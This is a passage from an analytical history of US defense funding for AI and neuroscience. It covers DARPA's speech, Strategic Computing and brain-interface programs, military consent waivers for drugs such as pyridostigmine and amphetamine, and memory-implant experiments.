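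The National Research Council nevertheless considers the amendment important, because it made clear to researchers that they would have to show military value. ARPA's computing office had once classified all its work as basic research. By the early 1970s more than half of its budget went to applied research, which also accounted for most of the budget's growth after 1971. The Pentagon transferred several basic computing programs to the National Science Foundation. ARPA's leaders had begun to emphasize military needs before Congress acted, so the amendment probably strengthened a change already under way.

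### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–1976

Lawrence Roberts, who became head of the computing office in 1969, divided its AI work into formal programs with their own budgets. In 1971 he started a program to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. Its chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, had written of "mad scientists and untrustworthy engineers" who thought such a machine possible.

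Roberts wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, including Licklider and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words, a limited subject, a quiet room and few speakers. Roberts accepted a five-year plan at $3 million a year and intended to follow it with five more years. The largest grants went to Carnegie Mellon, the Stanford Research Institute, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies.

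In 1976 a Carnegie Mellon speech recognition system called HARPY came closest to the goal. It recognized 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5 percent of the test sentences, while the target allowed 10 percent. It did this by comparing speech with a network of permitted sentences that its designers had prepared in advance. A narrow grammar makes the task easier because fewer words can come next at each point. The original targets had not specified how restrictive the grammar could be, and nobody had worked out the full test procedure when the research program began. Some researchers and ARPA managers therefore concluded that the program had failed.

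The agency, by then called DARPA, ended the program without funding the second five years. DARPA's director was George Heilmeier, whose eight questions the agency still uses to judge proposals. He had come from industry and wanted AI research to produce something useful. Licklider said the project had "met its main objectives, but that wasn't enough to save it", because it lacked an impressive device to demonstrate. Other observers blamed DARPA for imposing short-term milestones on an immature science. An official at the Office of Naval Research valued the work enough to later persuade DARPA's computing office to fund a study of what the program had achieved.

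Later events support the defenders. Two Carnegie Mellon students in the program, James and Janet Baker, had built a speech recognition system that contained no rules of English grammar. It used hidden Markov models to find the sequence of words most likely to have produced the sounds. Most AI researchers at Carnegie Mellon preferred to give computers explicit knowledge of language. The Bakers moved to IBM in 1975, founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986. They began selling software for continuous dictation in 1997, 21 years after the program ended.

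DARPA funded the unfashionable approach to speech research that eventually succeeded, but ended that funding before anyone could tell it would work. IBM's continued investment sustained the work until DARPA resumed funding speech research on a large scale in 1984.

### Vidal and the first brain-computer interfaces

Licklider's partnership between people and machines still required a keyboard or a screen pointer. In 1973 Jacques Vidal, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, suggested that a computer could instead use "observable electrical brain signals" to control prosthetic limbs or even spaceships. The following year ARPA began a program on "close-coupled" people and machines, also known as biocybernetics. Codon lists teams at Vidal's university, Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Rochester and Illinois, as well as a Navy health laboratory and a company.

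Vidal used scalp EEG to record evoked responses, the small voltage changes that follow a flash of light or another event. In an experiment published in 1977, a person looked at one of four points around a flashing checkerboard. The flash produced a different EEG pattern over the back of the head depending on where it fell in the person's field of view. A computer identified the pattern and moved a marker up, down, left or right, so the person could steer it through a maze on a screen.

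The experiment worked, but the computer inferred only where someone was looking, based on the brain's response to a flash. It did not read thoughts, and a person who looked away could not send a command. Emanuel Donchin's group at Illinois studied another evoked response, a voltage change about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected event. This response tends to shrink when a second task takes up a person's attention, so the group tested it as a measure of mental workload. One of the program's practical products, a "silent, fast typewriter", used electrodes that picked up muscle activity rather than brain signals.

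DARPA's interest then faded for about two decades. Slow computers and weak scalp signals limited what Vidal's method could do, and the program had no obvious military product to sustain it. The first interfaces therefore shaped their field much less than ARPA's AI grants shaped computer science. DARPA returned to brain interfaces in 1999 and later supported implants.

### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

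Robert Kahn, who headed DARPA's computing office from 1979, wanted to restore basic research and involve industry more. He helped design the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the agency announced in 1983 with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. It would pay for faster computers, machine vision, speech recognition and expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists.

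DARPA chose three applications to interest the armed services in this research. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" to advise the crew of a combat aircraft, the Army a land vehicle that could drive itself, and the Navy a system to help manage air battles. These applications were much more specific than anything Licklider had promised. About 60 percent of the money went to industry, and more than 20 of the 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defense companies.

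The table gives federal spending on AI research, including Strategic Computing, in millions of dollars. The figures come from the National Research Council.

| Funder | Basic, 1984 | Basic, 1988 | Applied, 1984 | Applied, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 21.6 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 151.0 |
| Rest of the Pentagon | 10.5 | 15.0 | 0.5 | 27.0 |
| Civilian agencies | 12.0 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| Total | 44.1 | 86.0 | 61.5 | 188.0 |

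Basic research funding nearly doubled in four years under Strategic Computing, while applied research funding tripled, almost all of it from the Pentagon. Civilian agencies increased their basic research spending fastest, and by 1988 they supplied about 41 percent of the total, up from 27 percent. The division between basic and applied work is somewhat arbitrary, but researchers also noticed a change in how DARPA treated them.

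Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which computer scientists in California had started in 1981 out of concern about nuclear war, opposed the plan. In 1984 three members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, argued that computers are least reliable in situations their designers did not foresee, which are common in battle. They thought the plan encouraged commanders to trust machines with judgments that machines could not make, and feared that faster automated decisions would leave people less time to catch mistakes. Another member, Terry Winograd of Stanford, warned about the effect of so much military money on universities.

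The group drew attention to these risks but did not stop the program. Technical problems hindered it more. In 1985 the Army's vehicle followed a paved road at walking pace, but rough ground, shadows and changing light made driving much harder, and DARPA dropped the vehicle before the end of the decade. Contractors tested the pilot's associate in simulators, but the Air Force never put it into regular service. The Navy's Pacific Fleet headquarters did use some of the program's planning software.

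DARPA's money also attracted private investors to companies that made specialized computers for AI. These companies collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others overtook their machines. Sun had also benefited from DARPA, through a separate program on computer chips. Universities bought 80 percent of Sun's first-year output with DARPA funds.

DARPA's supporters also cite DART, an AI program the military used in 1990 and 1991 to plan the movement of troops and supplies for the Gulf War. A former head of the agency said it "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial-intelligence technology". But the former head had a reason to defend the investment, and the claim leaves out what the same money might have achieved elsewhere.

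### From patient money to benchmarks

The quarrel over HARPY changed how DARPA judged language research. When DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on tests in advance. These developed into annual benchmarks, in which every team tried the same task on the same data so their scores could be compared. The National Bureau of Standards helped run them, and groups without DARPA contracts joined, including AT&T and the University of Cambridge. Teams quickly copied whatever scored best. The National Research Council credits this with moving good methods into products, but says it may have narrowed the range of methods people tried.

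Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023), in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, asked 26 language researchers how their field had changed. Senior academics remembered an earlier period when DARPA provided "patient money" without requiring products or statements of work. Researchers judged one another's small demonstrations by eye, in a community small enough that people knew and trusted one another.

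Statistical methods made measurement easier. In 1993 researchers released the Penn Treebank, a collection of text whose grammatical structure people had marked by hand. Researchers could now compete to build programs that reproduced the markings, and statistical systems increasingly displaced those built from handwritten rules. One person recalled that DARPA made measurement a condition of funding after Anthony Tether became its director in 2001: "show me the metrics". Others credited earlier program managers, and the speech tests of the 1980s support that account.

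The interviewees disagreed about whether this helped. Some said benchmarks brought people together and showed that some elegant theories did not work. Others said funders abandoned ideas that scored poorly at first, and blamed this for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Many also complained that a typical paper now had to raise a score by a couple of percentage points. The interviewees were often recalling events from decades earlier, and the team found some of them through other participants' recommendations. Gururaja and colleagues also analyzed published papers. These can show that methods changed, but not that DARPA caused the change.

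### Freedom or narrowing

The argument that defense funding left AI researchers free rests mostly on the 1960s. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Newell, who led the main AI centers, could work largely without concern for immediate applications. Newell later wrote that support on this scale "had not been in our wildest imaginings". But the National Research Council based its history of AI largely on published accounts and interviews with leaders of such centers, and used few records from the funding agencies. People whom ARPA turned down might describe the period differently.

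Critics argue that military money influenced even researchers who felt free. *Computing, research, and war*, published in Communications of the ACM, calls American AI research "mainly a story about military support". *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) draws on the historian Yarden Katz to argue that this support affected how researchers defined intelligence. On this account, they came to see people as information processors that solve abstract puzzles, a view that suits tasks such as recognizing objects for surveillance.

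The timing partly weakens this argument. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955, written for a private foundation, already assumed that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Newell and his collaborator Herbert Simon developed their ideas at a business school with money from the Ford Foundation, though the Navy and Air Force also funded their work. This view of the mind predated ARPA's grants, but the grants helped the people who held it build the leading laboratories and train the next generation of researchers.

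Civilian funders seem to have been impatient too. In Britain, a civilian research council commissioned a review of AI from the mathematician James Lighthill. His 1973 report was skeptical, and British support for the field fell sharply. Japan's industry ministry began a ten-year AI program in 1982, with ambitious goals that it also missed. But civilian money sometimes protected neglected ideas. Geoffrey Hinton, a leading advocate of neural networks, moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987, partly because he objected to military funding of AI, and a Canadian research institute supported him there.

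The terms of a grant also mattered, even within the Pentagon. DARPA's chip program, which started in 1978, allowed researchers to publish freely and supported work with only an indirect military use. A separate Pentagon chip program from the same period required direct military relevance and restricted publication. The National Research Council credits DARPA's program with new processor designs that companies quickly adopted, while the other program aimed at smaller improvements to industrial practice. This comparison suggests that looser terms worked better, although the programs also had different goals and contractors.

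On this evidence, defense money enlarged AI research and gave a few laboratories great freedom in the 1960s, and later conditions narrowed what many of them tried. It is harder to tell which topics would have grown under a different sponsor. Historians could look at the proposals that ARPA rejected, compare what similar scientists studied with civilian and military grants, and trace the 434 projects that reviewers disqualified under the Mansfield Amendment. The National Science Foundation requested extra money for 1971 partly to rescue good research that the Pentagon had dropped, so some of those scientists may have continued the same work for a civilian sponsor. If their research questions changed after the move, that would be evidence that the sponsor had influenced what they studied.

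## Stimulants, brain stimulation and a soldier's freedom to refuse, 1990–2026

A computer scientist who disliked ARPA's terms could look for another sponsor, but soldiers have much less freedom to refuse a drug or device that the military wants them to use. They must obey lawful orders, and even a commander's request can feel like an order because superiors control their assignments and promotions. Refusing may also endanger the rest of the unit.

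A soldier's rights also depend on why the military is offering the drug. In research, which aims to produce general knowledge, soldiers may refuse without penalty, and an ethics board reviews the study under the Common Rule. In medical care, civilians may decline almost any treatment, but according to a summary of US military law quoted by Tennison and Moreno, soldiers must accept treatment that makes them fit for duty. Commanders can also order healthy troops to take preventive medicine, such as a vaccine, and punish those who refuse. The same pill could fall into any of these categories, so a soldier's freedom to refuse it depends largely on who classifies it.

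### The Gulf War waiver

Iraq had already used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States sent more than half a million troops to the region. The Pentagon wanted to protect them with two products that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved for that purpose. *Military Use of Drugs Not Yet Approved by the FDA* (Rettig, 1999) examines the dispute that followed.

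One product was pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that troops would take before a possible nerve gas attack. Nerve gas kills by permanently disabling an enzyme that stops nerve signals to the muscles. Pyridostigmine temporarily binds some of that enzyme, shielding it from the gas. Doctors had long prescribed about ten times the planned dose for a muscle disease, so they knew much about its safety. But the evidence that it worked against nerve gas came only from animals, because exposing volunteers to the gas would have been unethical. The other was a vaccine against botulinum toxin.

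FDA rules required informed consent for such products unless obtaining it was "not feasible", an exception that at the time covered patients who could not answer. The Pentagon asked the FDA to extend the exception to combat. *The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of Rettig's study on GulfLINK, a Pentagon website about Gulf War illnesses, sets out the argument. Pentagon lawyers said the planned use was treatment, so the law against research without consent did not apply. Enrique Mendez, the Pentagon's top health official, wrote that "military combat is different". He argued that a commander could not excuse a soldier from a mission for refusing a drug, and that it would be wrong to send that soldier into danger unprotected.

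The FDA agreed, and on December 21, 1990, issued an interim rule that let its commissioner waive consent for a particular product in a particular operation. Each waiver required an ethics board's approval and the absence of a satisfactory alternative, and it expired within a year. By January 8, 1991, the commissioner had granted waivers for both products. Representative Christopher Shays later said at a House hearing that no sanctioned military exception to consent had existed before the war.

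Three days later, a soldier in Saudi Arabia sued under the name John Doe. Judge Stanley Harris dismissed the case on January 31. He ruled that the decision was a military one that courts should not review, and that collecting data on the drugs did not turn their use into research. The D.C. Circuit decided the appeal, *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991), in July, more than four months after the fighting ended. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then an appeals judge, wrote that courts could review the FDA's rule but that it was lawful.

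More than 250,000 troops took pyridostigmine. About half of one group of 41,650 soldiers reported side effects, and the group made 483 visits to clinics or aid stations, mostly for stomach or bladder problems. The FDA had granted the waiver largely because the Pentagon promised to tell troops about the drug. The FDA concluded in *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999) that the military had not distributed the required information sheet. Some soldiers took the wrong amount, and others ignored the order to take the drug.

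Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented Doe, argued that even the information sheet was misleading. The group said pyridostigmine could make the standard antidotes less effective against sarin and VX, two nerve gases other than the one the pill was meant for.

Events also undercut the claim that consent was not feasible. The military gave only about 8,000 doses of botulinum vaccine. It had too little for everyone at risk, so commanders in the Gulf made vaccination voluntary. The FDA concluded that they still did not routinely obtain informed consent. The agency also learned that the first military ethics board to review the vaccine had recommended asking for consent. A different military board then approved its use without consent, and the FDA could not establish whether that board knew of the earlier recommendation.

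Many veterans later blamed these products for chronic illnesses. According to a summary of Rettig's study posted on GulfLINK, the data did not support a link. But a federal advisory committee concluded in 2008 that pyridostigmine and pesticides had caused some of the illness. The military kept poor records, especially of who took the pills and how many they took, which made the question much harder to settle.

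### Waivers only from the President

In 1998 Congress took the power to waive consent away from the FDA. Under *Title 10—Armed Forces § 1107* of the U.S. Code, only the President may waive a service member's consent to an investigational drug for a particular military operation, and must do so in writing. The defense secretary must request the waiver personally and notify the congressional defense committees if the President grants it. Troops must receive written notice before their first dose, and their medical records must show both the notice and the drug.

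The FDA revoked its interim rule in 1999, after receiving 134 public comments, 119 of them in favor of revoking it. The replacement set stricter criteria for the President to apply. For example, the ethics board that approves a waiver must include at least three people from outside the federal government.

Congress loosened the law in 2004. The original version let the President waive consent if obtaining it was not feasible, contrary to the service member's interests, or contrary to national security. For the first two grounds, the President had to apply the FDA's criteria. Congress deleted those two grounds and the FDA requirement, leaving only national security. A 1999 executive order still tells the President to consider the FDA's criteria, but any later President can change it. The law therefore makes the President answerable for a waiver but does not itself require much medical evidence.

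These protections apply only while a product lacks the relevant approval. In October 2004 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon could not give troops an anthrax vaccine without their consent or a presidential waiver, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld*. The ruling applied until the FDA classified the vaccine as safe and effective for its intended use, which it did in 2005. The Pentagon later made the vaccine mandatory again for some troops.

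A related law, *§ 1107a. Emergency use products* in the U.S. Code, lets only the President waive a service member's right to refuse a product authorized for emergency use. The Pentagon did not need a waiver to require COVID-19 vaccination because it waited to issue the order until the day after the FDA fully approved a vaccine in August 2021.

### Amphetamine, modafinil and the Tarnak Farm bombing

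Military pilots have used amphetamine to stay awake since the Second World War. The drug increases alertness by making nerve cells release more dopamine and norepinephrine and by slowing the removal of both chemicals. It can also raise the heart rate and cause dependence. Modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, carries a lower risk of abuse. It also slows the removal of dopamine, but scientists do not fully understand how it keeps people awake.

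In the 1990s the Army researcher John Caldwell and his colleagues kept six helicopter pilots awake for about 40 hours and tested them in a flight simulator. Each pilot took amphetamine in one session and a placebo in another. The team measured how closely the pilots held their altitude, heading and speed, and recorded their mood and brain activity. The pilots flew more accurately on amphetamine.

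In a similar test, also with six pilots, modafinil improved performance on four of six maneuvers, but some pilots felt dizzy or sick. Caldwell's team later gave half the dose to ten Air Force pilots and still found a benefit. Tennison and Moreno cite a 2008 report for the Army that found the two drugs about equally good at reducing mental decline on long missions.

These trials suggest that both drugs help tired pilots control an aircraft. But the trials are small, and a pilot who can hold a steady altitude may still make a bad decision about whether to fire.

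That concern became public after Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers near Kandahar, Afghanistan, in April 2002. Schmidt and his flight leader, William Umbach, had seen gunfire from a training exercise at Tarnak Farm. A controller told Schmidt to hold fire, but Schmidt said he was acting in self-defense and dropped a bomb that killed four Canadians and wounded eight. Both pilots had taken Dexedrine, a brand of amphetamine that the Air Force issued as "go pills".

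At a military hearing in January 2003, defense lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired the pilots' judgment and that the Air Force had pressured them to take it. The Air Force answered that the pills were voluntary and made flying safer. Pilots signed a consent form, but under its terms a commander could declare a pilot who refused the drug unfit to fly a mission. The Air Force dropped the manslaughter charges. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and docked his pay, blaming poor discipline.

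The bombing is weak evidence that amphetamine causes such mistakes. The pilots were tired, believed they were under attack and did not know about the exercise. Nobody can tell what Schmidt would have done without the drug. The consent form is better evidence that pilots were under pressure to take it, because a pilot who wanted to keep flying had a strong reason to sign, even if the flight surgeon asked politely.

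The 1998 law does not clearly prevent this, because it reserves waivers to the President only when health officials decide that the rules for investigational drugs apply. Doctors can generally prescribe an approved drug for another purpose without such a decision.

### The JASON report

In 2008 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, assessed whether an enemy could gain an advantage by enhancing its troops. Williams (2008), in *Human Performance*, concluded that most available methods would make little difference in battle. The report used a simple model of combat devised by the engineer Frederick Lanchester:

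dA/dt = −k_B × B

dB/dt = −k_A × A

In the model, each side loses troops at a rate that depends on the other side's size and effectiveness, so k_A × A² − k_B × B² stays constant during the battle, where A and B are the numbers of troops on each side and k_A and k_B measure how effective each soldier is. Because the number of troops is squared and effectiveness is not, a given percentage increase in troops helps more than the same percentage increase in effectiveness. If side A is winning comfortably, making its soldiers 16 percent more effective reduces its casualties by about 16 percent, and adding 8 percent more soldiers has the same effect.

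In elite sport, the competitors are so evenly matched that a tiny improvement can decide who wins. JASON thought people often wrongly applied that intuition to war. It also warned that a "statistically significant" result may be real but too small to matter.

Sleep was the main exception. In the model, troops who needed six hours of sleep a night to stay sharp, instead of eight, would suffer 23 percent fewer casualties. But JASON thought such a breakthrough was unlikely soon, and the figure depends on a rough assumption about how performance falls as people lose sleep.

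JASON also described a caffeine trial with 68 men in Navy SEAL training. After 72 hours of hard exercise with almost no sleep, the share of targets they missed had risen from about 3 percent to 35 percent. Caffeine greatly improved some measures of alertness but improved their shooting only slightly. People also vary widely in how sleep loss affects them, so a drug's average benefit is a poor guide to whether a particular soldier needs it. In a separate experiment, 21 adults stayed awake for 36 hours, and after 24 hours their lapses on an attention test ranged from 10 to 120.

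The model is a useful check on exaggerated claims, but it leaves out rare, serious errors. One tired pilot who bombs an ally barely changes the average effectiveness of an air force. A drug that prevented such errors could be worth using even if it never changed who won a battle.

### Brain stimulation and faster learning

JASON was also skeptical about stimulating the brain from outside the skull. It agreed that magnetic fields and electric currents could change brain activity, but said scientists could not reliably predict or control the response. DARPA nevertheless funded research on transcranial direct current stimulation, which passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. The current slightly changes how readily neurons fire, and researchers hoped this would strengthen the connections neurons form during learning.

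One DARPA-funded team at the University of New Mexico trained volunteers to spot hidden threats, such as bombs, in pictures while applying an electric current to the brain. In results published in 2012, people who received a stronger current improved about twice as much as those who received a very weak one. In 2015, however, Jared Horvath and two colleagues pooled studies of healthy adults and found no reliable effect on thinking from a single session. Critics objected that the experiments were too different to combine. Even if they were right, a method that works only with particular tasks and settings would be hard to use across an army.

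DARPA announced another approach, Targeted Neuroplasticity Training, in 2016. Its researchers stimulated nerves outside the brain, particularly the vagus nerve, which runs from the brainstem to the chest and abdomen and has a branch in the ear. This stimulation causes the brain to release chemicals, including norepinephrine and acetylcholine, that help strengthen connections between active neurons. In principle, a pulse at the right moment could help a student remember a foreign word or an analyst recognize a target.

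In 2020 a team from the University of Pittsburgh and the University of California, San Francisco, reported one of the program's clearest successes, an experiment in teaching 36 English speakers to distinguish the four tones of Mandarin. Those who received mild ear stimulation while hearing the easier tones classified sounds about 13 percent better than the control group. Stimulation during the harder tones did not help. The effect might be specific to the easier tones, but it might also be partly due to chance because each group was so small. The experiment did not show whether anyone would learn to speak Mandarin faster.

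Air Force researchers tested stimulation of the vagus nerve in the neck on 40 service members who went without sleep for 34 hours. Those who received it did better on attention and multitasking tests and reported less fatigue than those who received a sham treatment. Other experiments with vagus stimulation have had mixed results. Researchers use different devices, currents and timings, so it is hard to tell a failed replication from a test of a different treatment.

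As with the fatigue headset, soldiers might lose the right to refuse a stimulator once the military issued it as ordinary equipment. Section 1107, the 1998 law on presidential waivers, covers drugs but not devices.

### The French and British committees

France's armed forces minister asked the Defence Ethics Committee, an advisory body, to consider technologies for augmenting soldiers before the military adopted them. The committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) covers methods that "cross the body barrier", including implants, modafinil and slow-release caffeine. It excludes virtual reality headsets and treats neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their own brain activity, as peripheral. It leaves unclear whether passing an electric current through the scalp counts as crossing the barrier.

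The committee made consent the general rule but allowed "justified exceptions", which officials would have to define formally. It recommended banning any enhancement that affects a soldier's free will when firing, could hinder a return to civilian life, or has unstudied side effects. It also said that enhancement should not normally justify longer duty hours or smaller forces. This would limit the use of go pills to make up for crew shortages.

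The committee's opinion does not bind the minister. The committee can embarrass a minister who ignores it, but it cannot stop a program. Florence Parly, the minister at the time, said invasive enhancement was not part of current plans but that "not everyone has our scruples", as The Independent reported. She also said the opinion was "not set in stone". A separate ethics committee reviews research on people, and French law requires such a committee's approval before a medical trial starts.

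In *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!*, Bourgois (2021) praised the opinion as putting France ahead of other countries on the issue. Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos (2021) criticized it in *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré*, arguing that altering a fighter's human characteristics was unjustifiable and that the debate should extend well beyond defense circles.

Britain's Ministry of Defence Research Ethics Committee has more power over a narrower subject. Research on people that the ministry conducts, funds or sponsors cannot begin without the committee's approval. The committee could stop a trial of modafinil on British pilots or insist on a better consent form. But its authority covers only research, so it could not stop a commander from giving pilots modafinil on operations once doctors had approved it.

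### Protection or pressure

Supporters of enhancement argue that a military that sends people into danger owes them every reasonable protection. Mendez made this case for pyridostigmine, and it also applies to fatigue, which can kill pilots. In *The importance of the study of cognitive performance enhancement*, Malish (2017) argues that military doctors should study enhancement deliberately but carefully. Soldiers would probably experiment even if doctors refused to study it. JASON cited a survey in which 90 percent of Special Forces soldiers said they used supplements, often with little evidence that these worked.

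Opponents answer that soldiers' consent is not free if they cannot safely refuse. Tennison and Moreno consider the risk of coercion much greater in the military than in civilian workplaces, where people may also feel they must take drugs to compete. Even without an order, an enhancement can become a requirement if pilots who decline it lose missions, or if commanders plan longer missions because they expect everyone to take it. The French committee also worried that enhancement could exclude some soldiers from their group.

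The case for overriding a refusal is strongest when the threat is deadly, good evidence supports the treatment, and no alternative exists. In 1991 nerve gas was a deadly threat and the Pentagon believed it had no alternative to pyridostigmine, but nobody had shown that the drug protected people. Amphetamine has better evidence from human trials, but a tired pilot may need it because of a schedule the commander chose, and commanders can often shorten missions, add crews or let pilots sleep instead.

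## DARPA's brain-interface programs and their ethics panels, 2002–2026

The military tested stimulants mostly on its own people. Most of the people who received DARPA's brain implants in tests were civilians with paralysis or epilepsy, who could refuse without disobeying anyone. Hospital ethics boards protected these patients. DARPA also asked outside ethicists for advice, but it is much less clear whether their advice changed anything DARPA built.

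### Brain-controlled arms

DARPA returned to brain interfaces in 1999, about two decades after Vidal's experiments, by funding research on monkeys. Codon credits that program with three firsts. One team built a device that helped monkeys reach and grasp objects. Another positioned a cursor by reading where a motionless monkey intended to move. A third showed that a few neurons in the motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement, could control a cursor.

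DARPA expanded this work in the early 2000s through a program called Brain-Machine Interfaces. Researchers recorded neurons in animals to learn which patterns of activity went with an intended movement, a sensation or a new memory. To control a cursor, they needed a decoder, a mathematical model that infers the intended direction of movement from new signals. They fitted the model to recordings of how fast each neuron fired as an animal moved in different directions. Codon gives no separate budget for the program but estimates that many of DARPA's brain programs received $50 million to $100 million.

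Revolutionizing Prosthetics began in 2006, cost more than $100 million, and aimed to give people who had lost an arm something better than a hook. Geoffrey Ling, an Army neurologist who had treated amputees in Afghanistan, led the program. Another of his programs, Human Assisted Neuro Devices, had the largest budget Codon found, at least $150 million. In 2012 a paralyzed woman, Jan Scheuermann, used electrodes in her brain to control a robotic arm and feed herself chocolate.

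Scheuermann could not feel what the arm touched, but Sanchez and Miranda's *Taking Neurotechnology Into New Territory* describes a later volunteer, Nathan, who could. Surgeons placed electrodes in his motor cortex and in the area that receives touch signals, where sensors in the robotic fingers triggered small currents. In 2016, while blindfolded, he correctly identified which robotic fingers a researcher was pressing and noticed when the researcher pressed two at once.

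The program also produced an arm that needs no brain implant. Wearers can control it with muscle signals or with sensors on their feet, and in 2014 the FDA allowed its maker, DEKA, to market it. The implants remained experimental. Codon concluded around 2023 that almost none of DARPA's brain research had become a widely used technology for troops or veterans.

### The BRAIN Initiative and implants for mood

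In April 2013 President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative, a national effort to develop better tools for studying the brain. DARPA was to supply $50 million of the roughly $110 million in the first plan, more than either of the two civilian agencies involved. According to Codon, DARPA provided more than $200 million between 2014 and 2016. Sanchez and Miranda put the agency's total at more than $500 million by about 2018.

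Some of that money paid for basic science, including work at Stanford on CLARITY, a method that makes brain tissue transparent so that scientists can see its structure in three dimensions without slicing it. DARPA also used the initiative to shift its research from movement and touch to mood and memory.

The mood program, Systems-Based Neurotechnology for Emerging Therapies (SUBNETS), began in 2013, and DARPA planned to spend about $70 million on it over five years. DARPA wanted a "closed-loop" implant, which records brain activity and delivers current only when it detects an unhealthy pattern. Doctors already treated some illnesses with implants that stimulated one place in the brain continuously. SUBNETS devices had to record from several places at once and determine in real time where and when to stimulate.

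The researchers recruited people who already had electrodes in their brains to treat epilepsy or Parkinson's disease. Up to half of them also had symptoms such as anxiety or depression. The researchers did not tell patients when they would switch on the current, to reduce the chance that expectation alone would improve their mood. One woman with severe anxiety suddenly reported having energy when the current came on, and agreed that this was how she felt on a good day.

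A SUBNETS team at the University of California, San Francisco, then tested 25 people with epilepsy. Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex, an area behind the eyes that helps regulate emotion, improved mood in those with moderate or severe symptoms of depression. Codon overstates this result by saying that stimulation helped relieve "severe depression" in all 25. Not everyone in the group was depressed, and the experiment measured mood during short periods of stimulation, not recovery from depression.

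### The memory-implant experiment

DARPA launched Restoring Active Memory (RAM) in November 2013 to build an implant for troops whose memory had suffered from brain injury or disease, and announced up to about $40 million for the first teams. The best-known experiment came from Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center and the University of Southern California, where researchers had spent years developing its method in animals. An earlier DARPA program had given them about $15 million, starting in 2009.

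The team targeted the hippocampus, which helps the brain form new memories. When a person takes in something new, neurons in one part of the hippocampus, called CA3, trigger a pattern of firing in a neighboring part, CA1. The team wanted to predict the CA1 pattern that should follow when memory works well, and then produce that pattern with small currents. Wicks, Witcher and colleagues note in *Improvement in Delayed Recognition Using a Novel Neural Prosthesis* that a simpler method, applying a fixed rhythm of current to the hippocampus, had impaired people's memory in several earlier experiments.

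Hampson, Song and colleagues reported the first human test in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (2018). The volunteers had epilepsy that drugs did not control, and surgeons had already put electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures began. Live Science's *Military-Funded Study Successfully Tests 'Prosthetic Memory' Brain Implants* reports that there were 15 patients. According to Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), the team altered neural firing patterns in eight patients.

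In the first session, each patient saw a simple image, such as a block of color. The screen went blank briefly, and the patient then had to pick out the image from four or five others. The researchers recorded activity in CA3 and CA1 throughout. For each patient, they used the trials the patient got right to build a separate mathematical model of how activity in one area led to activity in the other.

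In a later session the patient repeated the task while a computer recorded the CA3 neurons as the image appeared, calculated the CA1 pattern that should follow, and delivered it as pulses of current. Performance was 37 percent better on trials with this stimulation. The team also tested longer memory with distinctive photographs. Up to 75 minutes after seeing them, patients tried to identify the ones they had seen from sets of three pictures. Stimulation during the original viewing improved their performance by 35 percent.

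These percentages are relative, so a 35 percent gain raises the score of a patient who remembers 60 pictures in 100 to 81, not 95. DARPA's *Progress in Quest to Develop a Human Memory Prosthesis* (2018) explains that the patterns supported the process by which the hippocampus stores any memory but "did not directly reference specific memories," so the model did not read or insert a particular memory.

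The experiment was clever and its effect was large, but a study of eight people with epilepsy cannot show how the method would work in a soldier with a head wound. The patients also did the picture-memory task in a hospital, with temporary electrodes that doctors soon removed. Hampson told Live Science that the next step was to repeat the result in people without epilepsy, which would mean deciding when it was right to operate on someone only to improve memory.

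A second RAM team, at the University of Pennsylvania, trained software to predict whether patients would remember each word on a list, rather than trying to reproduce a pattern of firing. The software used recordings from up to 200 places across the brain, made while the patients learned the words. Neurology Reviews' *Brain Stimulation May Enhance Memory* (2018) reports that in 25 patients, the system delivered half a second of current whenever it estimated the chance of recall at below 50 percent. This made patients about 15 percent more likely to remember a word.

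### What followed the memory experiment

The Wake Forest team continued testing epilepsy patients, and in 2022 it compared those who had suffered a serious head injury, those with repeated milder injuries, and those with neither. *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients* (Roeder, Riley and colleagues, 2022) tested the live model from 2018 and a second method that used a fixed pattern, computed in advance, for each category of picture, such as animals or tools.

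| Group | Patients | Correct without stimulation | Correct with stimulation | Gain, both methods | Gain, live model | Gain, fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No head injury | 11 | 70.6% | 81.1% | 14.8% | 36.0% | 13.8% |
| Repeated milder injury | 7 | 65.1% | 75.4% | 15.8% | 26.1% | 12.7% |
| Serious head injury | 7 | 70.6% | 80.5% | 14.1% | 9.8% | 27.3% |

Roeder and colleagues concluded that stimulation helped people with brain injuries more than it helped the other patients. Their combined figures do not support this, since all three groups gained about 15 percent. People with serious injuries gained most from the fixed patterns but least from the live model, and some of these comparisons involved only two to five patients. The team also excluded pictures of buildings because stimulation had reduced performance on them. It justified this by saying that the category mixed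 houses with bridges and arenas, but excluding the worst results after seeing them makes the average look better.

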